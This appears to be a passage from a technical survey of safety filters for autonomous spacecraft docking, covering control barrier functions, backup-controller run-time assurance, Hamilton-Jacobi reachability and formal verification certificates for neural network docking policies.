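The closing speed c depends on the velocity, so the thrust now appears in ḣ. The rate a must be a deceleration the deputy can achieve in every permitted state. Its value is 0.0833 m/s² minus the worst tidal acceleration within 1 km and the Coriolis acceleration at 1 m/s, which leaves 0.078 m/s². The Coriolis term matters again because it can turn the deputy towards the chief.

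This barrier allows a closing speed of 3.7 m/s at 100 m, about nine times the benchmark's speed limit. It becomes stricter than the speed limit only in the last 31 cm before the 10 m boundary. In this task, a deputy that keeps the speed limit can therefore nearly always stop in time, so the collision constraint adds very little.

The stopping distance matters more when the permitted region is narrow. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, use such barriers to keep a servicing spacecraft inside an approach cone with a half-angle of 5 degrees and outside a sphere around its target. They switched off the constraints in the underlying controller so that only the filter enforced the limits. In 100 simulated captures of tumbling targets, the spacecraft never left the permitted zones. All the filters together, including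 those for its attitude and robotic arm, took at most 3.75 of the 100 milliseconds available per step. However, they set the braking figure to the full thrust authority without subtracting a worst-case natural acceleration, so their evidence that the spacecraft can always brake in time comes from the simulations rather than a bound.

### Docking within tolerances

*Robust Control Barrier Functions under High Relative Degree and Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) gives a general way to build thrust limits into the barrier itself. Many earlier constructions assumed unlimited thrust, so their safe sets may include states from which no command within the real limits can keep the spacecraft in the set.

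Take a constraint g ≥ 0, where g might be the distance to an obstacle, and suppose that some admissible thrust can always make g̈ at least a. Their simplest barrier is then

H = g − ġ²/(2a) if g is shrinking, and H = g otherwise

Their papers use the opposite sign, so that negative values are safe. H is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and they prove that it is a valid barrier for any choice of α. They also develop two other versions. One uses potential energy and suits cases such as an asteroid landing, where the available braking changes with position. The other predicts the trajectory.

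Docking needs a further change. A barrier that always leaves room to stop would never let the spacecraft make contact, and some docking mechanisms need a minimum speed at contact. In *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Breeden and Panagou treat docking as a controlled collision, with both a maximum and a minimum speed. Their example is a planar approach from behind, in a circular orbit at 400 km. The thrusters provide up to 0.082 m/s² per axis, almost the same as in the benchmark. The spacecraft has to make contact at between 0.07 and 0.12 m/s while staying within 3 cm of the docking axis. At a distance d from the docking point, their barrier requires

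(closing speed)² ≤ 0.12² + 2 × 0.057 × d

This allows 1.07 m/s at 10 m and 0.12 m/s at contact. The braking rate of 0.057 m/s² is nearly what remains of the 0.082 m/s² after subtracting 0.0226 m/s² for the Coriolis acceleration at the 10 m/s speed cap and 0.002 m/s² for disturbances.

The barrier enforces the maximum speed. To meet the minimum, the controller keeps the spacecraft just below the highest speed that the barrier allows. Disturbances can slow the spacecraft further, so the tolerance band has to be wide enough to allow for them. Here the check is 0.12 − (0.07 + 2 × 0.001) = 0.048 m/s, where 0.001 m/s is the largest disturbance in the velocity. Because the result is positive, the theorem guarantees contact in finite time at no more than 0.12 m/s. The guarantee of at least 0.07 m/s also requires the spacecraft to start close to the barrier, since if it starts too slowly it may make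 contact before gaining enough speed.

In a simulation with random disturbances, the spacecraft docked after 1,153 seconds at 0.11 m/s. It quickly came within 3 cm of the docking axis and then spent much of the approach near the outward edge of that tolerance. It stayed near the edge because flying forward along the orbit produces a Coriolis acceleration away from the Earth, which the nominal controller did not compensate for properly. The barrier kept the spacecraft within the 3 cm tolerance.

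Unlike most barrier results, the theorem covers liveness as well as safety. The liveness guarantee is for a controller that follows the barrier all the way to the target, so only the safety guarantee applies to a filter around a learned policy.

### When no admissible thrust exists

Putting ḣ ≥ −γh into a quadratic program for a chosen function h guarantees safety only if some thrust within the limits satisfies the inequality at every state the deputy can reach. At a state where no such thrust exists, the program has no solution and the filter has no safe command to send.

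The benchmark's speed limit has this problem if the thrusters are weak enough. With 0.1 N, which some of the docking studies use, the bound guarantees enough braking only within 1.07 km, and with 0.01 N only within 57 m. Beyond about 100 m on the y-axis, a deputy with 0.01 N that flies straight in at the limit cannot obey the rule, because the limit falls faster than the thrusters can slow the deputy. Whether h is a barrier function therefore depends on the thrust, even though its formula stays the same.

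The linear model makes the check manageable. Since ḣ is linear in the thrust, the best thrust at any state is at a corner of the ±1 N square, and for the speed limit its braking effect is (|ẋ| + |ẏ|)/(m·v) newtons per kilogram. Substituting the best thrust leaves a condition on the state alone, ḣ + γh ≥ 0, which must hold throughout the safe set. For the speed limit, a few inequalities were enough to prove it.

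For a less convenient barrier, a small optimisation can show that an admissible thrust always exists. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, study roughly the last 9 m of a planar approach, with thrust limited to 0.02 m/s² per axis. Their barrier h is a quadratic function of position and velocity together, so thrust appears in its first derivative. They take the best thrust at each state, then find the state where it leaves the smallest margin. After subtracting the worst disturbance, that margin is about 0.0163 per second (h has no units). Because it is positive, every state in the safe set has an admissible thrust. They then use most of the margin to allow for the filter's computation time.

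In the 120-second simulation, the unfiltered controller drove h down to −0.61, far outside the safe set, while all the filtered versions kept it above zero. The margin is stronger evidence for the theorem than the simulation because it covers every state rather than one trajectory, but it must be the true minimum over those states. An ordinary numerical optimiser can settle on the wrong state and overestimate the margin, so a strict proof needs a guaranteed lower bound, which is realistic to compute with only four state variables.

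If no formula passes the check, designers can instead define the safe set by simulating a backup controller. Constraints can also conflict, so that each allows some thrust but no thrust satisfies them all, as *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points out. When Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs gave each of five deputies its own filter, such conflicts caused about 9% of 2,000 simulations to fail.

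## Backup controllers and the states from which they can recover

A simplex monitor, which switches to a backup controller when the policy's command is unsafe, can work without a barrier formula. The on-board computer can simulate the backup, such as braking to a stop, from any state. The starting state is safe if the simulated deputy stays within its limits and ends up somewhere it can remain indefinitely. The states that pass this test make up the backup's *recoverable set*.

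Fighter aircraft already fly with a monitor of this type. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, whose backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the jet went into a dive. The system took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

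### The switching check

The switching design that Hobbs and colleagues set out repeats four steps each time the policy issues a command:

1. Predict the state one step ahead under the policy's command.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that predicted state for a fixed number of steps.
3. Test whether every simulated state obeys the constraints, and whether the last one lies in the *backup set*, a small set of states in which the backup can keep the spacecraft forever.
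4. If both tests pass, send the policy's command to the thrusters. Otherwise send the backup's command.

Suppose the deputy must stay at least 10 m from the chief. It is 10.5 m behind, closing at 0.2 m/s, and the policy commands no thrust. The backup can brake to a stop in about 0.25 m. After one second of coasting, the deputy would be at 10.3 m and the backup could stop it at 10.05 m, so the monitor accepts the command. A second later, the policy again commands no thrust. This would bring the deputy to 10.1 m, and the backup would then stop it at 9.85 m, inside the 10 m limit. The monitor rejects the command and brakes immediately, while the deputy is still at 10.3 m, because it has already checked that the backup can stop safely from there.

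If the deputy starts in a state from which the backup can recover, it never leaves the set of such states, whatever the policy commands. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another recoverable state. When the monitor rejects a command, the backup acts instead, and one step of the backup from a recoverable state also leads to a recoverable state. The general proof applies this argument at each step.

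Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup can be an unverified controller, such as an optimiser or even a neural network, because the monitor tests every recovery trajectory that the backup proposes. If the optimiser fails at some step, the spacecraft follows the last trajectory that passed. Simulating further ahead enlarges the recoverable set, but takes more computing time and makes the prediction more sensitive to errors in the model.

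### Where a deputy can wait

Under the CW equations, a deputy can wait indefinitely in several kinds of state. In the table, A is again the half-width of an ellipse along x.

| Waiting state | Required velocity | Fuel while waiting | Distance to the chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest on the y-axis | zero | none | constant |
| Hovering directly above or below the chief | zero | 1.9 m/s per orbit at 100 m | constant |
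| Coasting on an ellipse centred on the chief | ẋ = ny/2, ẏ = −2nx | none | between A and 2A |
| Coasting on a higher or lower circular orbit | ẋ = 0, ẏ = −1.5nx | none | at least the height difference, eventually growing without limit |

A backup controller can brake the deputy to a stop, but the deputy can stay there without thrust only if it is on the y-axis. Hovering 100 m above the chief would use up a total delta-v of 20 m/s in about ten orbits, or 18 hours. Hobbs and colleagues include the remaining propellant in the state and require that it never run out, so they build their backup sets from the two kinds of state in which the deputy stays near the chief without thrust, the rest points and the ellipses. The planner in *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* instead sends the deputy to a higher or lower circular orbit, which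 is safe but takes it away from its task.

Entering an ellipse takes about as long as stopping. A deputy 100 m behind the chief and approaching at 0.40 m/s must cancel its forward speed and gain 0.05 m/s downwards. This takes about 5 seconds at full thrust, during which the deputy moves 1 m closer. It then coasts around the chief at no more than about 0.10 m/s, passing 50 m below and 50 m above it. Near a keep-out zone, this backup can fail even where stopping works. With a 10 m zone, a deputy 15 m behind the chief can safely stop, but the centred ellipse through that point would take it within 7.5 m of the chief.

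An ellipse is useful as a backup only if the deputy obeys the speed limit throughout. The deputy does so on an ellipse centred on the chief in the orbital plane, because its speed never exceeds 2n·r and so is always at least 0.2 m/s below the limit. It can stay on this ellipse without using fuel as long as the chief's orbit is circular and the separation is small.

Out-of-plane motion adds a term to the earlier formula. Write α for the phase of the in-plane motion, so that x = A cos α and y = −2A sin α, and let z = B cos β, where both phases advance at the rate n. Then

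(2n·r)² − v² = 15n²A² sin²α + n²B²(4 cos²β − sin²β)

The right-hand side can now be negative. The worst case is a deputy that crosses the orbital plane when it is directly above or below the chief, because its speed is then n√(4A² + B²) while 2n·r is only 2nA. A lemma in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* leads to the same restriction. At slope 2n and without the 0.2 m/s allowance, it guarantees the speed limit only for ellipses in the orbital plane. The allowance covers most practical cases. When A is 100 m, for example, the deputy can move up to 340 m out of the plane without breaking the limit.

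The rest points and the ellipses also both require an exact velocity. If the deputy enters a centred ellipse with an error of 1 mm/s along the track, the ellipse drifts 18 m along the orbit per revolution. For an ellipse with A = 100 m, the path would reach the chief after about 11 orbits, or 18 to 19 hours. A backup that has to last longer needs occasional corrections. *Constrained Spacecraft Relative Motion Planning Exploiting Natural Motion Trajectories and Invariance* (Frey et al., 2017) uses closed ellipses surrounded by tubes that the controlled spacecraft cannot leave, and plans a manoeuvre by searching for a route through a network of these ellipses.

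Hobbs and colleagues also give an example with the full switching check. A 50 kg deputy with 0.5 N thrusters must stay outside a square that extends 0.5 km from the chief in each direction and obey a speed limit. The backup is an optimiser that searches for a trajectory ending on a closed ellipse outside the square. A state counts as recoverable if the optimiser finds such a trajectory.

### Doing nothing as a backup

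The simplest backup is to leave the thrusters off. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) uses this backup to protect against thruster failures and power loss. The filter calculates the coasting path from the closed-form CW solution and requires the path to stay clear of the chief for the next 500 seconds. According to the paper, only a check over an infinite time span would guarantee safety for all time.

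The difference matters because 500 seconds is only about a twelfth of an orbit. A deputy 400 m ahead of the chief and moving straight up at 0.103 m/s easily passes the 500-second check. But if its thrusters fail in that state, it coasts along half an ellipse and reaches the chief after 51 minutes.

Under the CW equations, checking a coasting path over a finite time can be enough. If the path has no drift, it repeats every orbit, so checking one orbit covers all time. If it drifts, the check can stop once the path has moved too far along the track to come back to the chief. A path that drifts very slowly may need to be checked over many orbits, but each point takes only a few multiplications to compute.

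### Using the gradient of the backup trajectory

A switching monitor replaces the policy's command completely, and near the edge of the recoverable set it may switch back and forth at every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this chattering can wear out actuators. Some designs hold the backup in control until a release condition is met. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) develops a smoother alternative that changes the policy's command only as much as necessary.

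Let φ(τ, s) be the state that the deputy would reach after τ seconds of the backup, starting from s. Let m be a safety margin, such as the distance to a keep-out zone or the unused part of the speed limit. The filter requires, for every τ up to the end of the backup simulation,

∇m · Φ(τ) · (As + Bu) ≥ −γ·m

with m and its gradient ∇m taken at the future state φ(τ, s). The factor As + Bu is the rate at which the present state changes under the thrust u. The matrix Φ(τ), the *sensitivity*, converts a small change in the present state into the resulting change τ seconds later, and ∇m converts that into a change in the margin. The whole condition is therefore a barrier condition on the future margin. A similar condition keeps the end of the trajectory in the backup set.

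Each condition is linear in the thrust, so a quadratic program can find the command closest to the policy's that satisfies them all, as it does for an ordinary barrier function. Position limits need no separate stopping-distance formula, because the thrust now affects the whole simulated trajectory. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* proves that these barriers have relative degree one under a mild controllability condition.

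The expensive part is usually Φ. For a nonlinear system, the filter has to compute it anew along every backup trajectory by solving a matrix differential equation, which *OcclusionCBF* (2026) writes out. The CW equations make this unnecessary if the backup is also linear. Suppose its thrust is u = −K(s − s*), where K is a fixed matrix of gains and s* is a rest point on the y-axis. The deputy's deviation from s* then obeys a linear equation with constant coefficients, and

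Φ(τ) = e^((A − BK)τ)

This matrix depends on τ but not on the deputy's state, so a designer can compute it once before the flight. For a coasting backup, K is zero and the entries of Φ are the coefficients in the coasting formulas. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also avoids the differential equation. Its backup reaches a target at a fixed time with the least control energy, and differentiating the formula for the backup's trajectory gives the sensitivity.

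A linear backup controller's sensitivity is a fixed matrix for each τ only while the controller stays within the thrust limits, and staying within them can make the backup weak. Suppose a linear controller moves a deputy from rest 100 m away towards a point close to the chief without overshooting. If the gains are high enough to use the full 1 N at the start, the deputy reaches 1.06 m/s, ignoring the small orbital terms, which is three times the speed limit at the distance where it reaches that speed. To stay within the speed limit throughout, the controller can start with only about 0.1 N. A backup that brakes at full thrust can recover from more states, but its sensitivity is no longer a fixed matrix for each τ.

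### Four filters on the same docking task

A safety filter can check safety with a formula (explicit) or by simulating a backup controller (implicit), and it can intervene by switching controllers or by optimising the command. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* tests all four combinations on a three-dimensional docking task with velocity limits. The paper tests each filter in one run from 9.85 km, and the implicit filters simulate the backup controller 5 seconds ahead.

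The relative computation times were 1.00, 3.25, 11.31 and 13.33. The fastest design checks a formula and switches, while the slowest simulates a backup and then solves a quadratic program. The paper gives no counts of violations or interventions. Each filter was run only once, so the test shows that the designs are feasible, but not which are safer or interfere less often.

The 5-second simulation suits this task's speed limit better than it would suit a keep-out zone. Five seconds of full thrust changes the deputy's velocity by only 0.42 m/s, so a fast deputy won't reach a waiting state in that time. This is acceptable for a speed limit wherever the thrusters can always brake hard enough, because braking starts to help immediately. It would be dangerous for a keep-out zone, because a deputy flying at 10 m/s needs two minutes and 600 m to stop.

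Hamilton and colleagues compared the same four designs during training. They trained 880 policies across several tasks, with ten random seeds per configuration, and found that policies learned best with the explicit switching filter. This is stronger evidence than a single run, but it concerns how well policies learn with each filter, not how well each filter protects a finished policy.

### When the backup is a poor judge

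A backup-based filter can reject a command even though the policy would have remained safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the fact that these filters check whether the backup would work now or one step from now, not whether the policy's own plan is safe. An alternative called gatekeeper simulates the policy for longer and searches for the latest time at which switching to the backup would still work. Gatekeeper accepts every command that the one-step check accepts.

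The designs were tested on a simulated robot in a narrow hallway with a moving obstacle and a side pocket where the robot could retreat. The robot moved as a planar double integrator, which is also a good approximation of the docking deputy over a few tens of seconds. It followed its original controller 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, 55.3% with the one-step switching filter, and 28.8% with the gradient-based filter. The robot reached its goal with gatekeeper, but with the other two it kept retreating to the pocket and never did. The percentages are averages over only five trials.

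For docking, the longer search requires the monitor to predict the policy's future commands, so the monitor needs a copy of the network and enough time to run it over many simulated steps. The safety proof still holds for any policy, because the monitor approves only trajectories that end with a working backup.

### The largest recoverable set

Each backup has its own recoverable set, and a better backup may have a larger one. The largest possible set, the *viability kernel*, contains every state from which some admissible sequence of thrusts keeps the deputy safe forever. When the benchmark's speed limit is the only safety constraint, the braking proof shows that every state within 11 km that obeys the limit is recoverable if the thrust can change continuously. Computing the kernel numerically becomes useful when there are obstacles, weak thrusters or restrictions on when the thrusters can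 fire.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes this set by giving each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the deputy would encounter if it used the best possible thrust from then on. A state is recoverable if its value is not negative. The computation starts with the present margin at each point on a grid over the state space and works backwards in time. At each step, it finds the thrust at each point that leads to the best value, then keeps the smaller of that value and the present margin. As with barrier functions, only the corners of the permitted thrust square need checking.

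*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the method to a deputy that can thrust for 60 seconds and must then let its thrusters cool for 300 seconds. A stopping-distance formula does not cover this case, because at 0.4 m/s the deputy coasts 120 m during the cooldown. The value function accounts for the thruster cycle. In simulated flight, the resulting filter kept the deputy clear of obstacles and took an average of 0.19 milliseconds per query.

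The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 51 points for each state variable, the numbers are:

| Problem | State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-plane motion | 2 | 2,601 |
| In-plane motion | 4 | 6.8 million |
| Motion in three dimensions | 6 | 17.6 billion |
| Motion in three dimensions with rotation | 13 | 1.6 × 10²² |

Solving in-plane and out-of-plane motion separately would reduce the six-variable grid by a factor of about 2,600, but the benchmark's speed limit couples them. A slightly stricter rule restores the split. Let p be the in-plane distance to the chief, and require both

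in-plane speed ≤ c₁ + 2n·p and |ż| ≤ c₂ + 2n·|z|

with c₁² + c₂² = 0.2². By the triangle inequality, a deputy that keeps both limits also keeps the original one. Each limit involves only its own part of the motion, and each thruster axis has its own 1 N, so two small computations can replace the large one. With c₁ = 0.19 m/s, in-plane motion loses almost nothing, and c₂ is 0.062 m/s.

The drawback of the split rule is that margin left unused in one part of the motion is no longer available to the other. For example, the rule rejects a deputy 100 m behind the chief that crosses the orbital plane at 0.1 m/s with no other motion, although this speed is far below the original limit of 0.41 m/s. The resulting recoverable set is valid but not the largest one.

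### Neural reach-avoid tubes

A grid is impractical for 13 variables, so in *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to approximate the value function. They require docking as well as safety, so they use a *backward reach-avoid tube*, the set of states from which the deputy can dock within a given time without hitting the target on the way.

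Training penalizes the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. This penalty is too weak to learn from over much of the state space, so the network also learns from costs that a trajectory optimizer calculates for sampled states. The time horizon grows in stages up to 10 seconds, and each stage begins only after the network passes a test on new states. Training took about 12 hours for a six-variable planar problem and 28 hours for the 13-variable one.

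In the planar problem, the network can be compared with a grid solution. The four translation variables are independent of the two rotation variables, so Thorup and colleagues solve each part on its own grid and take the larger of the two values. This shows that each part can reach its goal in time, but for both to be there together, the one that arrives first must be able to wait. On 500,000 sampled states, the network correctly classified 81% of the states inside the tube, as determined by the grid solution, and wrongly classified 0.15% of those outside as inside. A network trained by reinforcement learning correctly classified 96% of the states inside, but wrongly classified 59% of those outside as inside.

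In simulated flights from 10,000 random starts, the controller based on the learned function docked in 99.94% of planar runs and 98.88% of 13-variable runs. Of the 13-variable runs, 0.58% ended in a collision, and the remaining failures ran out of time. Each command took 16 milliseconds to compute. In a separate comparison over 500 starts, a controller that optimised a short trajectory at every step, using the same learned function, docked in 83% of runs and took nearly 13 seconds per command.

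These results are much better than the baselines', but the network lacks the guarantee that an exact Hamilton-Jacobi solution would provide. About 58 of the 10,000 flights ended in collisions, even with a learned safety filter. The average successful docking in the 500-start comparison took 32 seconds, more than three times the training horizon, so a typical flight begins outside the region that even an exact value function could certify.

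The model also has no disturbances, and the target does not tumble. Thorup and colleagues propose training with an adversary that represents disturbances and adding the target's rotation to the state. They also plan to adapt neural network verification to the learned value function.

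## Certificates for the neural network itself

A learned function like Thorup and colleagues' can serve as a proof only if a program checks it at every state in a region, not just at sampled states. Mandal and colleagues did this in 2024 for the two-dimensional docking task, and their proof covers docking as well as safety.

### One function for docking and safety

Let V be a function that assigns a number to every state s, and write s′ for the state one step later when the policy is in control. Choose a threshold β, a higher threshold α and a small positive number ε. V is a *reach-while-avoid certificate* if it meets three conditions:

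1. V(s) ≤ β at every starting state.
2. V(s) − V(s′) ≥ ε at every state outside the docking region where V(s) ≤ β.
3. V(s) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

A run starts with V at β or less. By condition 2, V falls at the first step, so it is still below β and condition 2 applies again. V therefore keeps falling until the deputy docks. The run never enters an unsafe state, because V is at least α in every unsafe state and α is greater than β. If ψ is the lowest value V can take, V can fall for at most (β − ψ)/ε steps, so the deputy must dock within that many steps.

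The conditions adapt those in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023), which used them for a range of systems. Without such one-step conditions, a verifier would have to chain together a copy of the policy for every step of the run, and docking takes 50 steps or more on average.

If a policy docks safely from every start within some fixed time, a certificate always exists. One example is the number of steps left until docking, which falls by exactly 1 at each step, with a very large value for states from which the policy fails. The hard part is finding a certificate simple enough to check, and Mandal and colleagues train a second neural network for this.

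### How the linear plant makes the check possible

When the policy chooses the thrust, the next state is

s′ = Ms + Nπ(s)

where M and N are the constant matrices of the one-step map and π(s) is the policy's thrust. If the certificate is a ReLU network like the policy, every part of condition 2 is piecewise linear, including the hard limit at 1 N, so Marabou can search for a state that violates it. It either returns such a state, called a counterexample, or proves that there is none.

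The policy has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate has two of 30. A query contains the policy once and the certificate twice, for s and s′, which makes 160 ReLU neurons. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations of neuron states. A verifier can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the networks are kept small because the problem is NP-complete and the running time can rise steeply with network size.

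In a companion paper, Mandal and colleagues describe trying polar coordinates, which simplify properties about the distance to the chief by making that distance a state variable. But the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the tool they used produced a piecewise-linear approximation that was too complex to verify, so they went back to x and y.

A proof of this kind also depends on the formula for s′ given to the verifier. In the formula for the new ẋ, both papers print F_x in one place where F_y belongs. Under the printed formula, 1 N of thrust along x would add 162 m/s in one second. This is presumably a misprint, since a policy could hardly learn to dock under such dynamics, but the proof applies to whatever formula is in the code.

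Newer verifiers do not require ReLU networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check certificates for systems that combine many types of nonlinear function. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes of states, but condition 2 applies to the irregular set where V(s) ≤ β. The tutorial therefore surrounds this set with a box and checks that, at every state in the box, either V(s) is above β or V falls as required.

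### Training the policy and certificate together

Before looking for a certificate, Mandal and colleagues made the policy easier to verify. They cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, reducing the network from about 68,000 weights to about 560. They removed two of its inputs, the current speed and the current speed limit, because both are nonlinear functions of the state. They trained it from 5 m away instead of 150 m. They also changed the reward to measure distance as |x| + |y| and added a term to discourage the spiral approaches that earlier policies had flown.

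They then repeated three steps:

1. Train the policy and the certificate together until no sampled state violates the conditions.
2. Use Marabou to search the whole region for a violation.
3. If it finds one, add several states near the counterexample to the training data and return to step 1. If it finds none, the proof is complete.

The thresholds are β = 1 and α = 1.00001, and Marabou checks for a fall of ε = 10⁻⁷ per step. Training requires a fall of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times as much, so that small errors between the samples are less likely to break the condition.

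When x and y start within ±a metres, a state counts as unsafe if it breaks the speed limit or if |x| or |y| exceeds a + 1. The position bound is there to limit the region Marabou has to search. For the speed limit, Marabou uses the piecewise-linear enclosure with 400 directions, which symmetry reduces to 101 when working with absolute values.

Their most effective simplification was *filtering*, which fixes the certificate's value at −10 in the docking region and 1.2 in the unsafe region instead of training the network to output suitable values there. Condition 3 then holds automatically, and Condition 2 becomes easier to learn. Without the filter, an untrained network might assign some docking states a value above β, and a policy that correctly steps into the docking region would appear to violate Condition 2. With the filter, the verifier only has to check that each step avoids the unsafe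 region and either docks or lowers the value by ε.

### From ±3 m to ±11 m

Even a filtered certificate works only close to the chief. To cover starts farther away, Mandal and colleagues build a chain of policies, each with its own certificate. In their largest example, the first policy docks from starts within ±3 m. The second starts within ±5 m and aims to reach either the docking region or any safe state where the first certificate's value is at most β, from which the first policy provably docks. Three more stages extend the starts to ±7, ±9 and ±11 m.

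In flight, a simple rule selects the policy for the starting position and hands over to the next policy when the state enters that next policy's certified region. The spacecraft must therefore store five policies and the certificates that trigger the four handovers, a total of about 7,000 weights.

The table shows how many of five attempts to train and verify a certificate produced a proof. Each attempt was limited to 12 hours.

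| Starting x and y | Plain certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ±1 m | 1 | 5 | – |
| Within ±2 m | 0 | 5 | – |
| Within ±3 m | 0 | 2 | 5 (two stages) |
| Within ±4 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two or three stages) |
| Within ±5 m | 0 | 0 | 5 (two to four stages) |
| Within ±11 m | – | – | 5 (five stages) |

Mandal and colleagues implemented the earlier method themselves to produce the plain certificates, so the comparison isolates the effect of filtering but does not measure how well the existing software would do.

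The proofs for ±11 m took 7.7 hours on average, with the fastest taking 5.7 hours and the slowest 9.1. The total computing effort was greater than these times because each stage builds on the fastest of five attempts at the previous one, and only two of the five attempts at the first stage succeeded.

### What the proof covers

The deputy starts at rest, at most 15.6 m from the chief. It stays within a square of ±12 m, where the speed limit is between 0.200 and 0.235 m/s, and it docks without exceeding the limit at any control step. The proof also covers moving deputies whose state has a certificate value of at most β, but the paper does not report how large that set is.

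This is a small part of the original task, which starts 150 m out. It also doesn't overlap with the verification competition's starting box, where x and y are at least 70 m. At 12 m, full thrust is more than 2,000 times the tidal acceleration, so the proof hardly tests the orbital terms. A fall of 10⁻⁷ per step also leaves almost no room for model error. (For the same reason, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, look for certificates that remain valid when the dynamics are perturbed.)

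The tiny ε also loosens the bound on docking time. If V ranges from 0 to 1 outside the docking region, the proof only limits a single stage to 10 million steps, or 116 days. Policies for this task usually dock in about a minute, but the proof guarantees only that docking happens eventually, and the model does not limit fuel.

This was still a substantial result because, according to Mandal and colleagues, existing methods could not verify these properties on this benchmark before 2024.

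### Proof by k steps

The companion paper uses *k-induction* instead. The verifier chains k copies of the policy and the plant, starts from an arbitrary state in a region, and checks that some property holds k steps later.

Mandal and colleagues check that after k steps, either |x| + |y| or |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by more than a fixed amount. This is weaker than requiring the deputy to be closer to the chief after k steps, a property that fails because a deputy that is moving away needs time to turn round.

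They verified this for all positions within ±25 m and velocity components within ±0.2 m/s. To keep the queries manageable, they split the region into 71 parts and used the smallest k that worked in each. k ranged from 1 to 12 and averaged 5. Run times ranged from 0.02 seconds to 72 minutes and totalled about 3.8 hours. The parts near the chief were the hardest because the deputy makes more complicated manoeuvres there.

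The result rules out a deputy that drifts away forever. While the deputy is not getting closer, its speed has to keep falling by a fixed amount. Speed cannot fall below zero, so the deputy must eventually move closer.

But a deputy can get closer to the chief at some point without ever docking. A deputy that swung back and forth past the chief, always 1 m to one side, would satisfy the property forever, because it would get closer on the way in and slow down on the way out. To exclude such behaviour, Mandal and colleagues would also have to prove that a deputy keeps making progress once it starts to approach, which they leave to future work. The property also does not guarantee that the deputy stays inside the ±25 m region, and the proof no longer applies once it leaves. The region is larger than the one for the certificates and includes deputies that are already moving at the start, but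 the conclusion is much weaker.

### Is it still the same policy?

One could object that these proofs do not apply to the policy that reinforcement learning produced. The engineers chose a smaller network with different inputs and a different reward. The certificate method then changed the weights each time Marabou found a counterexample. It therefore does not show whether an already trained docking policy is safe.

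This doesn't matter for a spacecraft that will fly the final network, because the conditions refer only to the final weights and the proof is equally valid however the engineers arrived at them. No proof was possible for the original network because it lacks the property being verified, so the engineers had to change it. When Mandal and colleagues applied k-induction to the benchmark's 256-neuron policy, they found counterexamples in many regions for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest about 0.7 m from the chief, moves steadily away, and turns back only after many steps.

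The objection is stronger when the original policy has qualities worth keeping, such as low fuel use or the ability to work from 150 m away, because the certificate protects neither. Mandal and colleagues report how long the proofs took but not how much fuel the certified policies use, so the effect of certification on fuel use is unknown. The method is also of little use to a regulator who receives a finished network and may not alter it. One can freeze the policy and train only the certificate, but no certificate exists if the policy fails from even one starting state. Even if the policy always succeeds, irregular spiral trajectories may require a certificate too large to verify.

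A policy can also be repaired without retraining. Kresse and colleagues certified one of theirs after changing its command in five small cells, which leaves its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

### A bound on how far two runs can differ

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger network without retraining it. The docking controller is a standard linear law plus a correction from a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The analysis allows each thruster's strength to be off by up to 5% and includes a disturbance force d.

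Their certificate concerns the difference δ between the states of two runs. They look for a matrix P for which the quadratic function δᵀPδ keeps falling when neither run has a disturbance. This relies on the plant being linear, which makes such differences evolve the same way everywhere. For the network, they use the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so when a neuron's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more than the input did. These facts turn the search for P into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

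If the program has a solution, two undisturbed runs from any two starts converge towards each other. For disturbed runs from the same start, the result is a bound on the *incremental gain* g:

Σ|δ|² ≤ g² · Σ|d₁ − d₂|²

The sums are over all steps, and d₁ and d₂ are the disturbances in the two runs. For example, if g = 1.15 and one run receives an extra push of 0.1 N for one second, the positions in the two runs never differ by more than 11.5 cm.

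The size of the program depends on how much detail about the network it keeps:

| Method | Approximate matrix size | Gain bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer of the network | 520 | 1.15 |
| Last two layers, with the earlier ones summarised | 270 | 1.23 to 1.48 |
| One overall sensitivity for the whole network | 10 | 1.79 to 2.10 |

For this network, the most detailed version still runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. On two artificial test systems with 50 neurons per layer, it ran out of memory at 80 layers, while the intermediate version could handle 5,000.

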